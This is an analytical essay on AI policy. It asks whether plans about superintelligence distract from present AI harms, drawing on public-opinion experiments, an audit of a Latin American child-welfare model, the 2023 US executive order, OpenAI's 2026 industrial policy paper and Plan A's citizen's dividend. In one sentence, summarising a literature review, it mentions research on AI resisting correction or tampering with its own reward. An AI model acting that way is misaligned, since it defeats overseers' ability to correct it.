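If the argument holds for public opinion, people who read about extinction should care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

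Hoes and Gilardi sorted participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* so that the style was constant. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how reading about catastrophic risks changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

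| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Any effect on their worry about immediate harms was mostly a slight increase. The one sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third, larger experiment repeated the question and found no drop. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to.

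This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes readers worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate every danger as serious, while an editor has limited space on the front page. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines on one occasion, not of years of coverage. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the alignment community's main forum, went further and called the common claim about distraction simply untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise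 and the agendas of institutions.

Campaigners who fear extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people planning for superintelligence have more trouble getting the public's attention than people concerned with present harms, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

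### Who checks the systems already in use?

Governments are more likely than readers to have to choose between addressing present and future harms, since an official who tests new models for dangerous abilities cannot spend the same hours inspecting welfare software. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe what goes unnoticed when nobody inspects such software. In 2019 and 2020, their AI auditing organisation, Eticas, examined a model that a Latin American government was using to find children at risk. The model covered 3.9 million children, drew on 280 pieces of information about each child and family, and suggested an alert for children with scores in the top 5 percent.

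The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection program that involved separation from the family, but officials presented the score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five targets and kept this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuses without entering such a program, so the model favored those who resembled past cases and missed those the authorities had never noticed.

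The model's advertised accuracy was also misleading. It scored 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families, and most of the others were easy to rank correctly. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed roughly one in four of the children who were later separated. It scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had not trained it on that age group. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

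Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of this sort in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, though researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Eticas did much of the work the paper counts and would benefit from more demand for audits, but that interest hardly explains such a small number.

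Galdon Clavell and Magaard direct their complaint about superintelligence at the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes' international network has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget at 10 million dollars, without giving a source, and the staff at a few dozen people. They say the institutes test the newest models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference, but have no mandate to monitor a system once it is in use. "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present," they write. They add that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny below the institutes, while most of the global South has none.

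The omission is clear if their account of the mandates is right. Displacement is harder to find. Eticas finished the child-welfare audit years before governments founded the first safety institutes, so the institutes can't be why it was shelved. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves offer a different explanation, that nobody who pays for these systems insists on independent evaluation. Their figures support this. Eleven institutes with an average of 10 million dollars each would cost about 110 million. Brazil's national AI plan commits about 4.25 billion dollars through 2028 and sets aside less than half of one percent of it, at most 21 million, for oversight. The rest of that plan is a better place to look for money to audit Brazilian systems than the safety institutes' budgets.

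Expertise may be different, because a government with only a handful of AI specialists might assign them all to the international network and have nobody left to examine its own welfare software. Work on superintelligence would then fully displace work on present harms. Kenya would be a good place to check whether this happens.

### What the 2023 executive order required

O'Sullivan's main legal example is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. He acknowledges that it mentions civil rights, competition, labor and discrimination. But he says its strongest obligations are for developers of large models, who must share technical information with the government and show that the models stay within specified safety limits.

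The text of the order (Federal Register, 2023) supports his point about the private sector. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. The sections on workers and civil rights mostly called for reports and guidance. The labor secretary had 180 days to publish best practices for employers, and other agencies then had to "consider" encouraging people to adopt them. The order encouraged housing finance regulators to consider using their existing powers against biased lending models.

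O'Sullivan is wrong about the safety limits, because the reporting rules did not set any. Under those rules, a company whose tests found something alarming only had to tell the government.

He also passes over the government's own use of AI, where the order was strictest. Section 10.1 called for minimum safeguards whenever a federal agency's AI affected people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to apply the safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. They had to test systems in realistic conditions, check whether results differed between demographic groups, and consult affected communities. If AI contributed to a decision against someone, the agency had to tell that person and, where practicable, have a human reconsider the decision. Agencies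 could get an extension of up to a year, their own AI officers could grant waivers, and national security systems were exempt. Even with those exceptions, requiring agencies to stop using a harmful system is stricter than requiring a report about a powerful one.

The order treated companies roughly as O'Sullivan says, but it treated agencies in almost the opposite way. It did little for a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software, but at least on paper it did a lot for someone whose federal benefits depended on an algorithm.

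None of this was in force when O'Sullivan wrote about the order in the present tense. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (notes to the U.S. Code), and another order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation also ended the reporting rules for large models. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its memo with one that kept several of the safeguards, including impact assessments and appeals. The rules about present uses therefore lasted longer than the rules about frontier models, contrary to what the diversion argument would predict.

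O'Sullivan's European example also shows that one law can address both present harms and anticipated risks. He complains that the EU's AI Act devotes a section to anticipated risks from the most capable models. But most of the Act concerns uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and legislators didn't have to remove those provisions to include that section. His British example is stronger, because the Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, was a new body with a mandate centered on extreme risks. Even there, he would need to show that ministers would otherwise have spent the money on enforcing discrimination law rather than on something unrelated to AI.

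### What safety researchers study

O'Sullivan also argues that donors close to effective altruism have used their money to shape what researchers study. Alignment research and work on present harms have mostly had different funders, though the simplest version of this complaint treats their money as a single pool. A technology donor who stopped paying for alignment research would not necessarily start paying for audits of welfare systems. Researchers are easier to divert than donations, because a young computer scientist can take only one job and will tend to choose the better-paid field.

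In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed work published under the name of AI safety. They searched two large academic indexes on 1 November 2023, followed up references from eleven influential papers, and narrowed about 2,800 results to 383. They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors that a system makes when its data are mislabeled, corrupted or unusual. The next largest concerned lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and systems whose workings nobody can explain. The smallest covered undesirable behavior, such as an AI resisting correction or tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

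Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering and that people are wrong to equate it with fear of extinction. They worry that this mistake drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI threatens extinction, and that it makes the public resist sensible precautions. Their conclusion should reassure anyone who thinks the whole field neglects present problems in favor of future ones.

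Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review provides less evidence about whether plans for superintelligence draw attention and money away from present harms. As they point out, their search left out forums and most preprints, where the alignment community publishes much of its work. They also counted papers and did not measure how much money each subject received. Their search terms were variations on "safe", "robust" and "align", with no separate term for fairness or discrimination, so the review cannot show whether research on those subjects grew or shrank. And a paper on noisy data may deal with a present problem, such as face recognition that is unreliable in bad light, without helping people who face discrimination or settling whether the police should have the system.

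### What does a plan about catastrophe owe its readers?

The "Stochastic Parrots" statement responded to a letter, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard were writing about safety institutes, so applying their complaints to the four texts requires further argument. Surveillance does have some place in the texts. Scher and colleagues list it among the lesser risks of AI, and it would help the small groups that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear might seize power. In *AI 2027*, the present-day harm to ordinary people is mostly job loss.

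The plans' main mechanisms control large amounts of compute, so they largely miss wrongful automated decisions. The child-welfare model used about a billion pieces of data. Even going through them a million times would take less than a millionth of the 10²² operations at which Scher and colleagues' treaty begins to require approval. That model, and nearly every system that AI ethics researchers have audited, would fall outside the treaty. Plan A's chip inspections and ceilings on training would miss these systems too. Its citizen's dividend would give money to a mother whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged as a danger to her child, but no way to contest the decision.

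Whether leaving out present harms is a gap in a plan depends on the plan's purpose. A treaty against nuclear tests does not have to regulate hospital X-rays, and leaving them out does not show indifference to patients. Scher and colleagues can likewise write an agreement about one danger, provided that they don't present it as a complete policy for AI. The omission is harder to justify in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, which is about preparing institutions for much more than one danger, because institutions that cannot yet check a benefits algorithm are poorly prepared for what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

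Even a narrow plan has to address the present harms it could make worse. An agreement that tracks chips and restricts research gives governments new powers, which some would use against critics or minorities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so readers can fairly ask them for safeguards, even if they regard the rest of the AI ethics agenda as other people's responsibility.

Present harms can also contribute to catastrophe. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, argued in 2022 that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. If she is right, a plan that covers only the most advanced systems is incomplete even as a plan to prevent catastrophe.

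The child-welfare audit is a warning for Plan A in particular, because the plan hands power to AI systems based on researchers' confidence that those systems are aligned. The Latin American officials also had reason to be confident, since their model scored 0.94, but it had the wrong target and the report explaining this was never published. One audit cannot show how often that happens. But Plan A depends on governments commissioning honest tests, publishing bad results and acting on them, and audits of ordinary systems are one of the few ways to find out whether governments do this.

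## Why did critics distrust OpenAI's plan for workers and the public?

Critics of OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper published on 6 April 2026, objected to who was making the proposals. OpenAI sells AI, had helped to defeat a bill containing some of the same ideas, and made almost no commitments of its own. Critics could hardly complain that the paper left out present concerns, because it begins with jobs, taxes and benefits and turns to dangerous AI only in the second half.

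### Who would have to act?

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, an issue of the company's newsletter, lists eleven ideas for the economy and nine for safety. One of the most ambitious is a public wealth fund, a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings, including people who own no stocks. The government would have to create the fund, and on funding, OpenAI writes only that policymakers and AI companies should "work together" on how to start it.

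*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a newsletter essay published the same day, compares the proposed fund with existing ones. Norway taxes its oil industry at about 78 percent, and Alaska's constitution reserves a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. OpenAI names no rate and offers none of its own shares or revenue. Even so, the essay considers the fund perhaps the most substantial idea in the paper.

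The tax proposal would need Congress too. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the wage taxes that fund much of the American safety net will bring in less. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI suggests policymakers could rely more on taxing capital, for example through higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI also mentions taxes related to automated labor. Such a law would apply to OpenAI like any other company and could eventually cost it a great deal. But the company suggests no rate or date, and a tax on "sustained" returns might exempt a firm that is still losing money.

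Under OpenAI's plan, governments would encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week for a limited time with no loss of pay, as long as output and service stayed the same. Someone who now works 40 hours would have to produce a quarter more per hour to meet that condition. If the trial worked, the saved hours could become a permanently shorter week or paid time off. Employers could refuse to take part, and OpenAI doesn't offer to run a trial itself.

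Employers would also have to provide the "worker voice", a formal way for workers to discuss the use of AI at work with management. OpenAI wants workers to be able to prioritize uses that remove dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks. It doesn't commit to such an arrangement for its own staff or contractors.

Under the "right to AI", governments would treat access to AI as they once treated access to electricity, and make sure everyone could afford it. OpenAI would gain customers. When the United States brought power to farms in the 1930s, a federal agency lent most of the money to farmers' cooperatives, so the farmers owned the lines. A subsidy for using ChatGPT would not change who owns AI.

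OpenAI wants governments and industry to develop auditing standards and a network of auditors to prepare for a time when a small number of highly capable models need audits before and after release. Companies would also share information about failures, misuse and near-misses with the authorities. OpenAI already had voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes that test advanced models, but the April paper didn't add a binding one.

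OpenAI itself promised to collect feedback, hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and fund research on these and related ideas. The research program offers grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares the credits to a coupon for the company's own store and contrasts the grants with OpenAI's annual revenue of about $25 billion.

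OpenAI has some binding obligations, but they come from outside the paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had challenged the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, describes the conversion's terms. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Almost a year later, the coalition saw limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job. These powers concern safety and the company's mission, and they don't oblige OpenAI to pay into a wealth fund or bargain with anyone.

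### Marketing, doublespeak and cover

The paper's best-known critics work mostly in law and policy, and none were labor scholars. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, is the closest to AI ethics. Paul Nemitz is a law professor and former director for fundamental rights at the European Commission. Anton Leicht, Lucia Velasco and Soribel Feliz work on policy, and Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

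Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls OpenAI's paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". For example, Salvaggio finds no role for government in the proposal to help workers start companies in which AI handles the overhead, and concludes that it is a product pitch. This is a little unfair, because the proposal also includes small grants and model contracts, which would presumably come from a public program. It is still an odd remedy for people who have lost their jobs to AI, since most of them have never wanted to run a business.

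Salvaggio's better example comes from the safety half of the plan, where OpenAI recommends structured ways for the public to influence alignment so that engineers and executives don't decide it in private. "OpenAI could implement this tomorrow," Salvaggio writes. That seems right, since the company can ask the public how its models should behave without a new law, public money or competitors' consent.

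Salvaggio also thinks OpenAI is passing its safety work to the public sector. The company promised its "superalignment" team 20 percent of its compute, gave it 1 or 2 percent on aging hardware, and then disbanded it. Now it wants governments to develop tools that detect risks and prevent misuse. This history is a good reason to ask what OpenAI will pay for, though a company that does too little safety research itself can still sensibly ask for public research.

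Salvaggio also worries that the wealth fund would tie social programs to the success of the AI industry. OpenAI's version would invest in many firms that use AI, so citizens would not depend only on OpenAI and its rivals. But voters who receive a payment from AI profits would still have some reason to resist rules that reduce those profits.

Salvaggio mostly reads the proposals as advertising, while Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, compares them with the company's lobbying. OpenAI fought the California bill. According to two European watchdog groups, it also helped Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including the parts about copyright and discrimination. Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act.

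This is stronger evidence than tone. But part of Nemitz's case concerns Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, which lobbied with an industry association to keep the energy use of individual European data centers secret. Microsoft's lobbying doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the same.

Nemitz also suspects that OpenAI favors audits because small competitors could not afford them. That fits poorly with the charge that OpenAI fights real oversight. California's SB 1047 would have imposed audits only on developers of very expensive models, so a company that wanted a barrier against small rivals had a reason to support it. OpenAI may have wanted a barrier on its own terms, but Nemitz would need more evidence to show that.

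*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calling OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He was less concerned with whether OpenAI meant what it wrote. New taxes and a national fund are major changes that somebody has to fight for in Congress. A company that talks about them as though they will happen on their own can oppose the modest rules on offer today while appearing to favor more ambitious ones.

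Leicht also said that good faith would mean the AI industry putting its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. When the paper came out, industry money was instead funding Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly candidates and was campaigning against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Its biggest donor was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

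Feliz, a former technology adviser in the Senate, thought the ideas were old rather than wrong. The Senate held nine forums on AI in late 2023, and Feliz told Goldman that people there had already said "all of it". Feliz thought the plan lacked a way to get from naming the solutions to building them. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) also finds the ideas old, but praises the parts that would reduce regulation and rejects the redistribution as a failed idea. Nicastro would presumably have been more hostile to a plan with the detailed mechanisms Feliz wanted.

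### Did OpenAI propose what it had helped to defeat?

Salvaggio argues that OpenAI now proposes much of what it helped defeat in SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI had opposed the bill and, according to Salvaggio, lobbied Newsom for the veto. The company's current proposals resemble some of the bill's provisions more than others.

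| SB 1047 | Nearest idea in OpenAI's paper | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly outside audit of whether the developer was obeying the law | Outside audits of a few highly capable models, before and after release | Close, but OpenAI sets no start date |
| Reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours | A system for telling authorities about failures, misuse and near-misses | Close; OpenAI adds near-misses but no deadline |
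| A written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down | Shared plans for containing a dangerous model | Partial; OpenAI prepares for an emergency and puts no duty on each developer |
| Plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups | The "right to AI" | Weak; a public cluster would let people build AI, not only use a company's |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None among the 20 ideas | Missing |
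| Lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm | None among the 20 ideas | Missing |

Salvaggio is right about audits and incident reports, which OpenAI now recommends in a vaguer form. The parallel between CalCompute and the "right to AI" is much looser. Salvaggio also includes OpenAI's "mechanisms for public input" in the comparison but names nothing similar in the bill. The two missing provisions support Salvaggio's suspicion better than the similarities do, because outsiders learn about misconduct from whistleblowers and use lawsuits to hold a company liable for it.

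Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state, rather than the federal government, making the rules. Nemitz recalls the company arguing instead that the bill would threaten AI's growth and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI could have held both objections, and either could lead a company to oppose a bill while agreeing with some of its aims. But if its real objection was to state regulation, one would expect it to have kept opposing state laws.

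In its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which Bores wrote) and Illinois's SB 315. It describes these as measures for public reporting, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability, so within two months it had endorsed one of the provisions missing from the April paper. OpenAI also wants Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models. It thus took the definite positions on specific laws that Nemitz and Feliz had asked for.

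The change is less impressive because California and New York had already enacted their laws. SB 53 requires no outside audit. Calvin accuses OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while legislators were debating it, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass a federal framework that would replace state laws on the same risks. Nobody has written that law yet, so it is unclear whether it would strengthen or weaken the rules.

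The SB 1047 comparison also provides no evidence about the economic half of the paper, because the bill didn't cover wages, hours or benefits. Neither Salvaggio nor Nemitz cites a case of OpenAI lobbying against a wealth fund or a shorter work week. Critics can show that OpenAI has promised little on these subjects, but they haven't shown that it works against its own proposals.

### Does OpenAI's interest discredit its ideas?

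Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". OpenAI's proposals would leave the company considerable freedom, under limits it had largely helped to define. Velasco did not think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, but concluded that the conversation should not end with the company that started it.

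A company that writes a list of policies also chooses what to leave out. Nemitz points out that OpenAI's list of 20 ideas omits antitrust enforcement, which could break up or restrain the largest AI companies. Readers who debated only the listed ideas would not consider it. This objection is more useful than the charge of criti-hype, which rests on a general suspicion of motives.

OpenAI's arrangements for the discussion also fit Velasco's concern. The company collected the comments in its own inbox, will choose who gets the grants, and hosts the meetings at its own workshop. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and had stopped accepting new ones. A congressional committee could hold the same discussion in public and call witnesses OpenAI would not invite.

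Self-interest doesn't explain everything in OpenAI's paper, though. OpenAI suggests higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains, as The Decoder also reported. It even concedes that the gains from AI may concentrate in a few firms like itself, an admission that *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* quotes with some surprise. A company that wanted only favorable publicity could have left this out. Leicht would answer that OpenAI loses nothing by promising expensive measures if Congress is unlikely to act on them. That is plausible, but OpenAI's opponents can now quote the paper in a tax debate.

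In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the Searchlight Institute expects the company to look after its shareholders but sees a "solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in its paper and urges lawmakers to hold OpenAI to them. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything the public sector has yet produced.

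Some critics also saw merit in the paper. Velasco agreed that governments are behind and that most still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a change in the structure of the economy. Feliz credited OpenAI with acknowledging in writing the failings of American institutions and safety nets. Calvin, who had more reason than most to be hostile, called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents and liked its ideas on auditing, incident reporting and limits on government use of AI.

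### Do workers get any power?

The 20 ideas in OpenAI's plan include labor concerns such as job quality, pay, hours, benefits, retraining and unemployment. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, warns that employers use AI to monitor workers and push them to work faster in unsafe ways. OpenAI's formal channel would at least give those workers somewhere to complain.

The plan is much less clear about what workers could do if the complaint failed. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* reports that the word "union" appears only once in the plan's 13 pages, in the proposal for a 32-hour week, and that collective bargaining is never mentioned. The omission is strange in a plan that invokes the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, because the Wagner Act of 1935 required employers to bargain with their workers' unions. Nemitz adds that those reforms came from organizing and political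 struggle against fierce corporate resistance. Nemitz's example of a shorter week that lasts, the 35-hour week in Germany's car industry, rests on binding agreements with unions.

Under OpenAI's proposal, an American warehouse worker could tell management that a scheduling program leaves too little time to lift things safely, and management could listen but keep the program. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors them. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. German workers can therefore delay or change a system rather than only comment on it.

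A channel for comments still has some value. TechEquity (2025), an American group that campaigns on technology's effects on workers, considers collective action the most effective way to change how workplaces are run. But only a minority of American workers belong to a union, and some are legally barred from forming one, so TechEquity also looks for other routes, preferably ones that workers use together. OpenAI's proposal could become such a route if a law protected the people who spoke up and required employers to respond.

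Unions have already won enforceable terms elsewhere. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, studied three unions that had secured job protections related to AI for some 30,000 workers in the United States, Italy and Ireland. OpenAI could have recommended similar agreements without adopting a radical theory of labor relations.

One idea in OpenAI's plan, the adaptive safety net, relies less on employers' goodwill. It would expand cash support, training and wage insurance automatically once the disruption from AI passed a set threshold, so workers who had just lost their jobs would not have to persuade a new Congress to help them. OpenAI does not specify the thresholds or the funding, so the mechanism is incomplete, but it could become an enforceable right, unlike a conversation with management.

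OpenAI presented the paper as a starting point for discussion, and 13 pages can't be expected to include draft legislation. But the paper is more specific about expanding the electricity grid, which OpenAI's data centers need, than about making employers listen to workers. For the grid, it suggests investment credits, subsidies, equity stakes and a new federal power to speed up long-distance transmission lines. It gives no comparable list for workers' influence. None of its 20 ideas is about data workers either, although OpenAI depends on their work and could improve the terms in its own contracts without waiting for a law.

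In its June 2026 agenda, OpenAI lists partnerships with labor organisations but describes them mainly as a way to train workers in AI skills. It wants to develop portable benefits, tax reform, wealth funds and safety nets with policymakers. It mentions collective agreements only for data center construction, where it supports incentives for project labor agreements, which settle pay and conditions with construction unions before work begins. It proposes nothing similar for customer support staff, whose jobs Altman has predicted will be "totally, totally gone".

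## Would a citizen's dividend give unions what they ask for?

Plan A would send every American adult a regular payment that soon exceeds what most people earn today. OpenAI proposed a wealth fund without naming a sum, so Plan A is the better test of whether money would satisfy critics from the labor movement. The payment would address the fear that people who lose their jobs to AI will be poor. But unions also want influence over how employers use AI, which a payment of any size wouldn't give them.

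### How much would Plan A pay?

In the scenario, 8 percent of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, compared with about 60 percent of adults today. By 2033, companies are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the plan. If each agent did as much in an hour as a person does in 20, together they would do the work of about five billion people working 40-hour weeks.

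Published accounts differ on the size of the dividend. Benzinga gives $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The 2032 figure also appears in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the alignment community's main forum, and the two later figures appear in the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the plan's authors. But Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* starts the dividend a year later, at $25,000 in 2033, and has it reach $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander worked on earlier drafts, so these numbers may come from one of them. The difference hardly matters by 2035, but it would matter a great deal to someone laid off in 2032, who would receive no dividend until 2033 under Alexander's version.

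On the higher figure, a couple would receive $90,000 in the first year, slightly more than the median American household's income of about $84,000 in 2024. Well-paid workers' incomes would still fall at first, because everyone would get the same amount regardless of what they used to earn.

The published sums account for Alexander's expectation that AI will make most goods far cheaper. If prices fell to a tenth of what they are now, a check for $100,000 would buy what $1 million buys today, and it would appear in the scenario as $1 million. An ordinary cost-of-living adjustment would shrink the payment every year as prices fell, so the government ties it to compute instead. The dividend then rises as factories produce more chips.

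This adjustment overstates what the dividend would be worth to some people. Robots can make furniture cheaply, and Kokotajlo expects them to put up new apartment buildings too, but they can't add land next to the school that someone's children already attend. A family that spends most of its income on rent in a crowded city might be able to buy many more appliances with its million, but not much more space.

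### Selling permits for robots

The money for the dividend comes from permits. The countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that they can all monitor, and they limit growth in robot and compute production to fourfold a year. Companies want to expand much faster than that, so permits to add capacity become valuable. Governments auction them, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, and the US government pays most of the proceeds to American adults.

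*Plan A by AI 2040* quotes enough of the plan to check whether permit sales could fund the dividend. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, plus computing power equal to 5 billion H100s (an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used since 2022), and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If every robot needed a permit that year, robot permits would raise $16 trillion. Paying $45,000 to each of some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion, or three quarters of that revenue, not counting sales of compute permits.

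The numbers are consistent with each other, but they depend on American companies wanting 80 million robots six years from now. The dividend's first-year cost is far more than the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends in total each year. If robots arrive late, permits will be cheap and the dividend small. That is less of a problem if jobs also disappear late, but it would be a serious one if software replaced office workers while robots were still clumsy, unless the permits for compute made up the difference.

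Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permits for data centers alone could pay for a larger welfare state, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. The newsletter adds that Plan A's economic model leaves out most of the frictions that slow real economies, and that it assumes inherently human work adds almost nothing to output. Teachers and nurses, who have some of the strongest unions in America, could reasonably object to that assumption.

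Today's economy is still very different from the scenario. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of American national income, and most households live mainly on what they earn from work.

Labor's share of income could fall sharply without making workers poorer. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) points out that workers' total income depends on both labor's share and the size of the economy. In its example, an economy without AI grows 2 percent a year per person and pays 60 percent of its income to labor. After ten years, labor would receive the equivalent of 73 percent of today's output. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, output after ten years would be 2.6 times today's, and labor would need only 28 percent of it to receive the same amount.

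This is a good reason not to panic about the labor share over the next few years. It is less reassuring in Plan A, because the labor share doesn't measure how widely labor's income is spread. Nearly all of that income would go to the 8 percent who still had jobs, and most other people would depend on the dividend.

### Income and a say

The AFL-CIO's eight principles on AI do not include a cash payment. It published them in October 2025, nine months before Plan A, so they are not a reply to it. They begin with stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining. The AFL-CIO also calls for limits on harmful uses of AI at work, training designed around workers' needs, and a place for workers in AI research and development.

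A claim on income entitles people to money but not to a say in decisions about how work is organised, such as whether a robot sets the pace of a warehouse or whether a nurse can overrule a program that ranks patients. Someone who owns ten shares in a company, for example, collects dividends but has no influence. Workers can also have a say without owning any shares, as when a German works council delays the introduction of monitoring software.

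Plan A is generous with income, but none of Alexander's introduction, the forum review, or Rodriguez and Cox's summary mentions a role for unions or collective bargaining. Given what the AFL-CIO asks for, this looks like a gap. Workers would still have jobs to bargain over, though a planner might answer that there would be few left. The 8 percent of American adults still working would be more than 20 million people, and the other jobs wouldn't all vanish at once. Having a say would matter most to workers in the years before 2036, while employers were deciding which tasks to automate and on what terms.

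Workers might also want a say in decisions made beyond the workplace. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for organising and funding worker and community groups so that they can take part wherever key decisions about AI are made. The article is about the AI economy in general, but in Plan A those decisions would include how many robot permits to issue and how fast to raise the ceiling on AI training. Governments make these decisions in the scenario, and a union federation could ask to take part without disputing anything else in the plan.

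### What a strike costs an employer

Even a worker who cares only about money has a reason to want more than a dividend. Workers can stop working if an employer breaks its promises, and that threat has won them much of what they have. People who live on a dividend have no labor to withhold, so they may have trouble defending it.

The table shows what a one-day strike would cost a hypothetical parcel company if people did most of the work and if they did very little. The company makes $1 million in sales a day and pays its workers 60 percent of the value of the work they do. The figures leave out fuel, rent and other costs.

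| | People do 90 percent of the work | People do 5 percent of the work | People do 5 percent, but no parcel moves without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost | $900,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wages saved | $540,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Net cost to the company | $360,000 | $20,000 | $970,000 |

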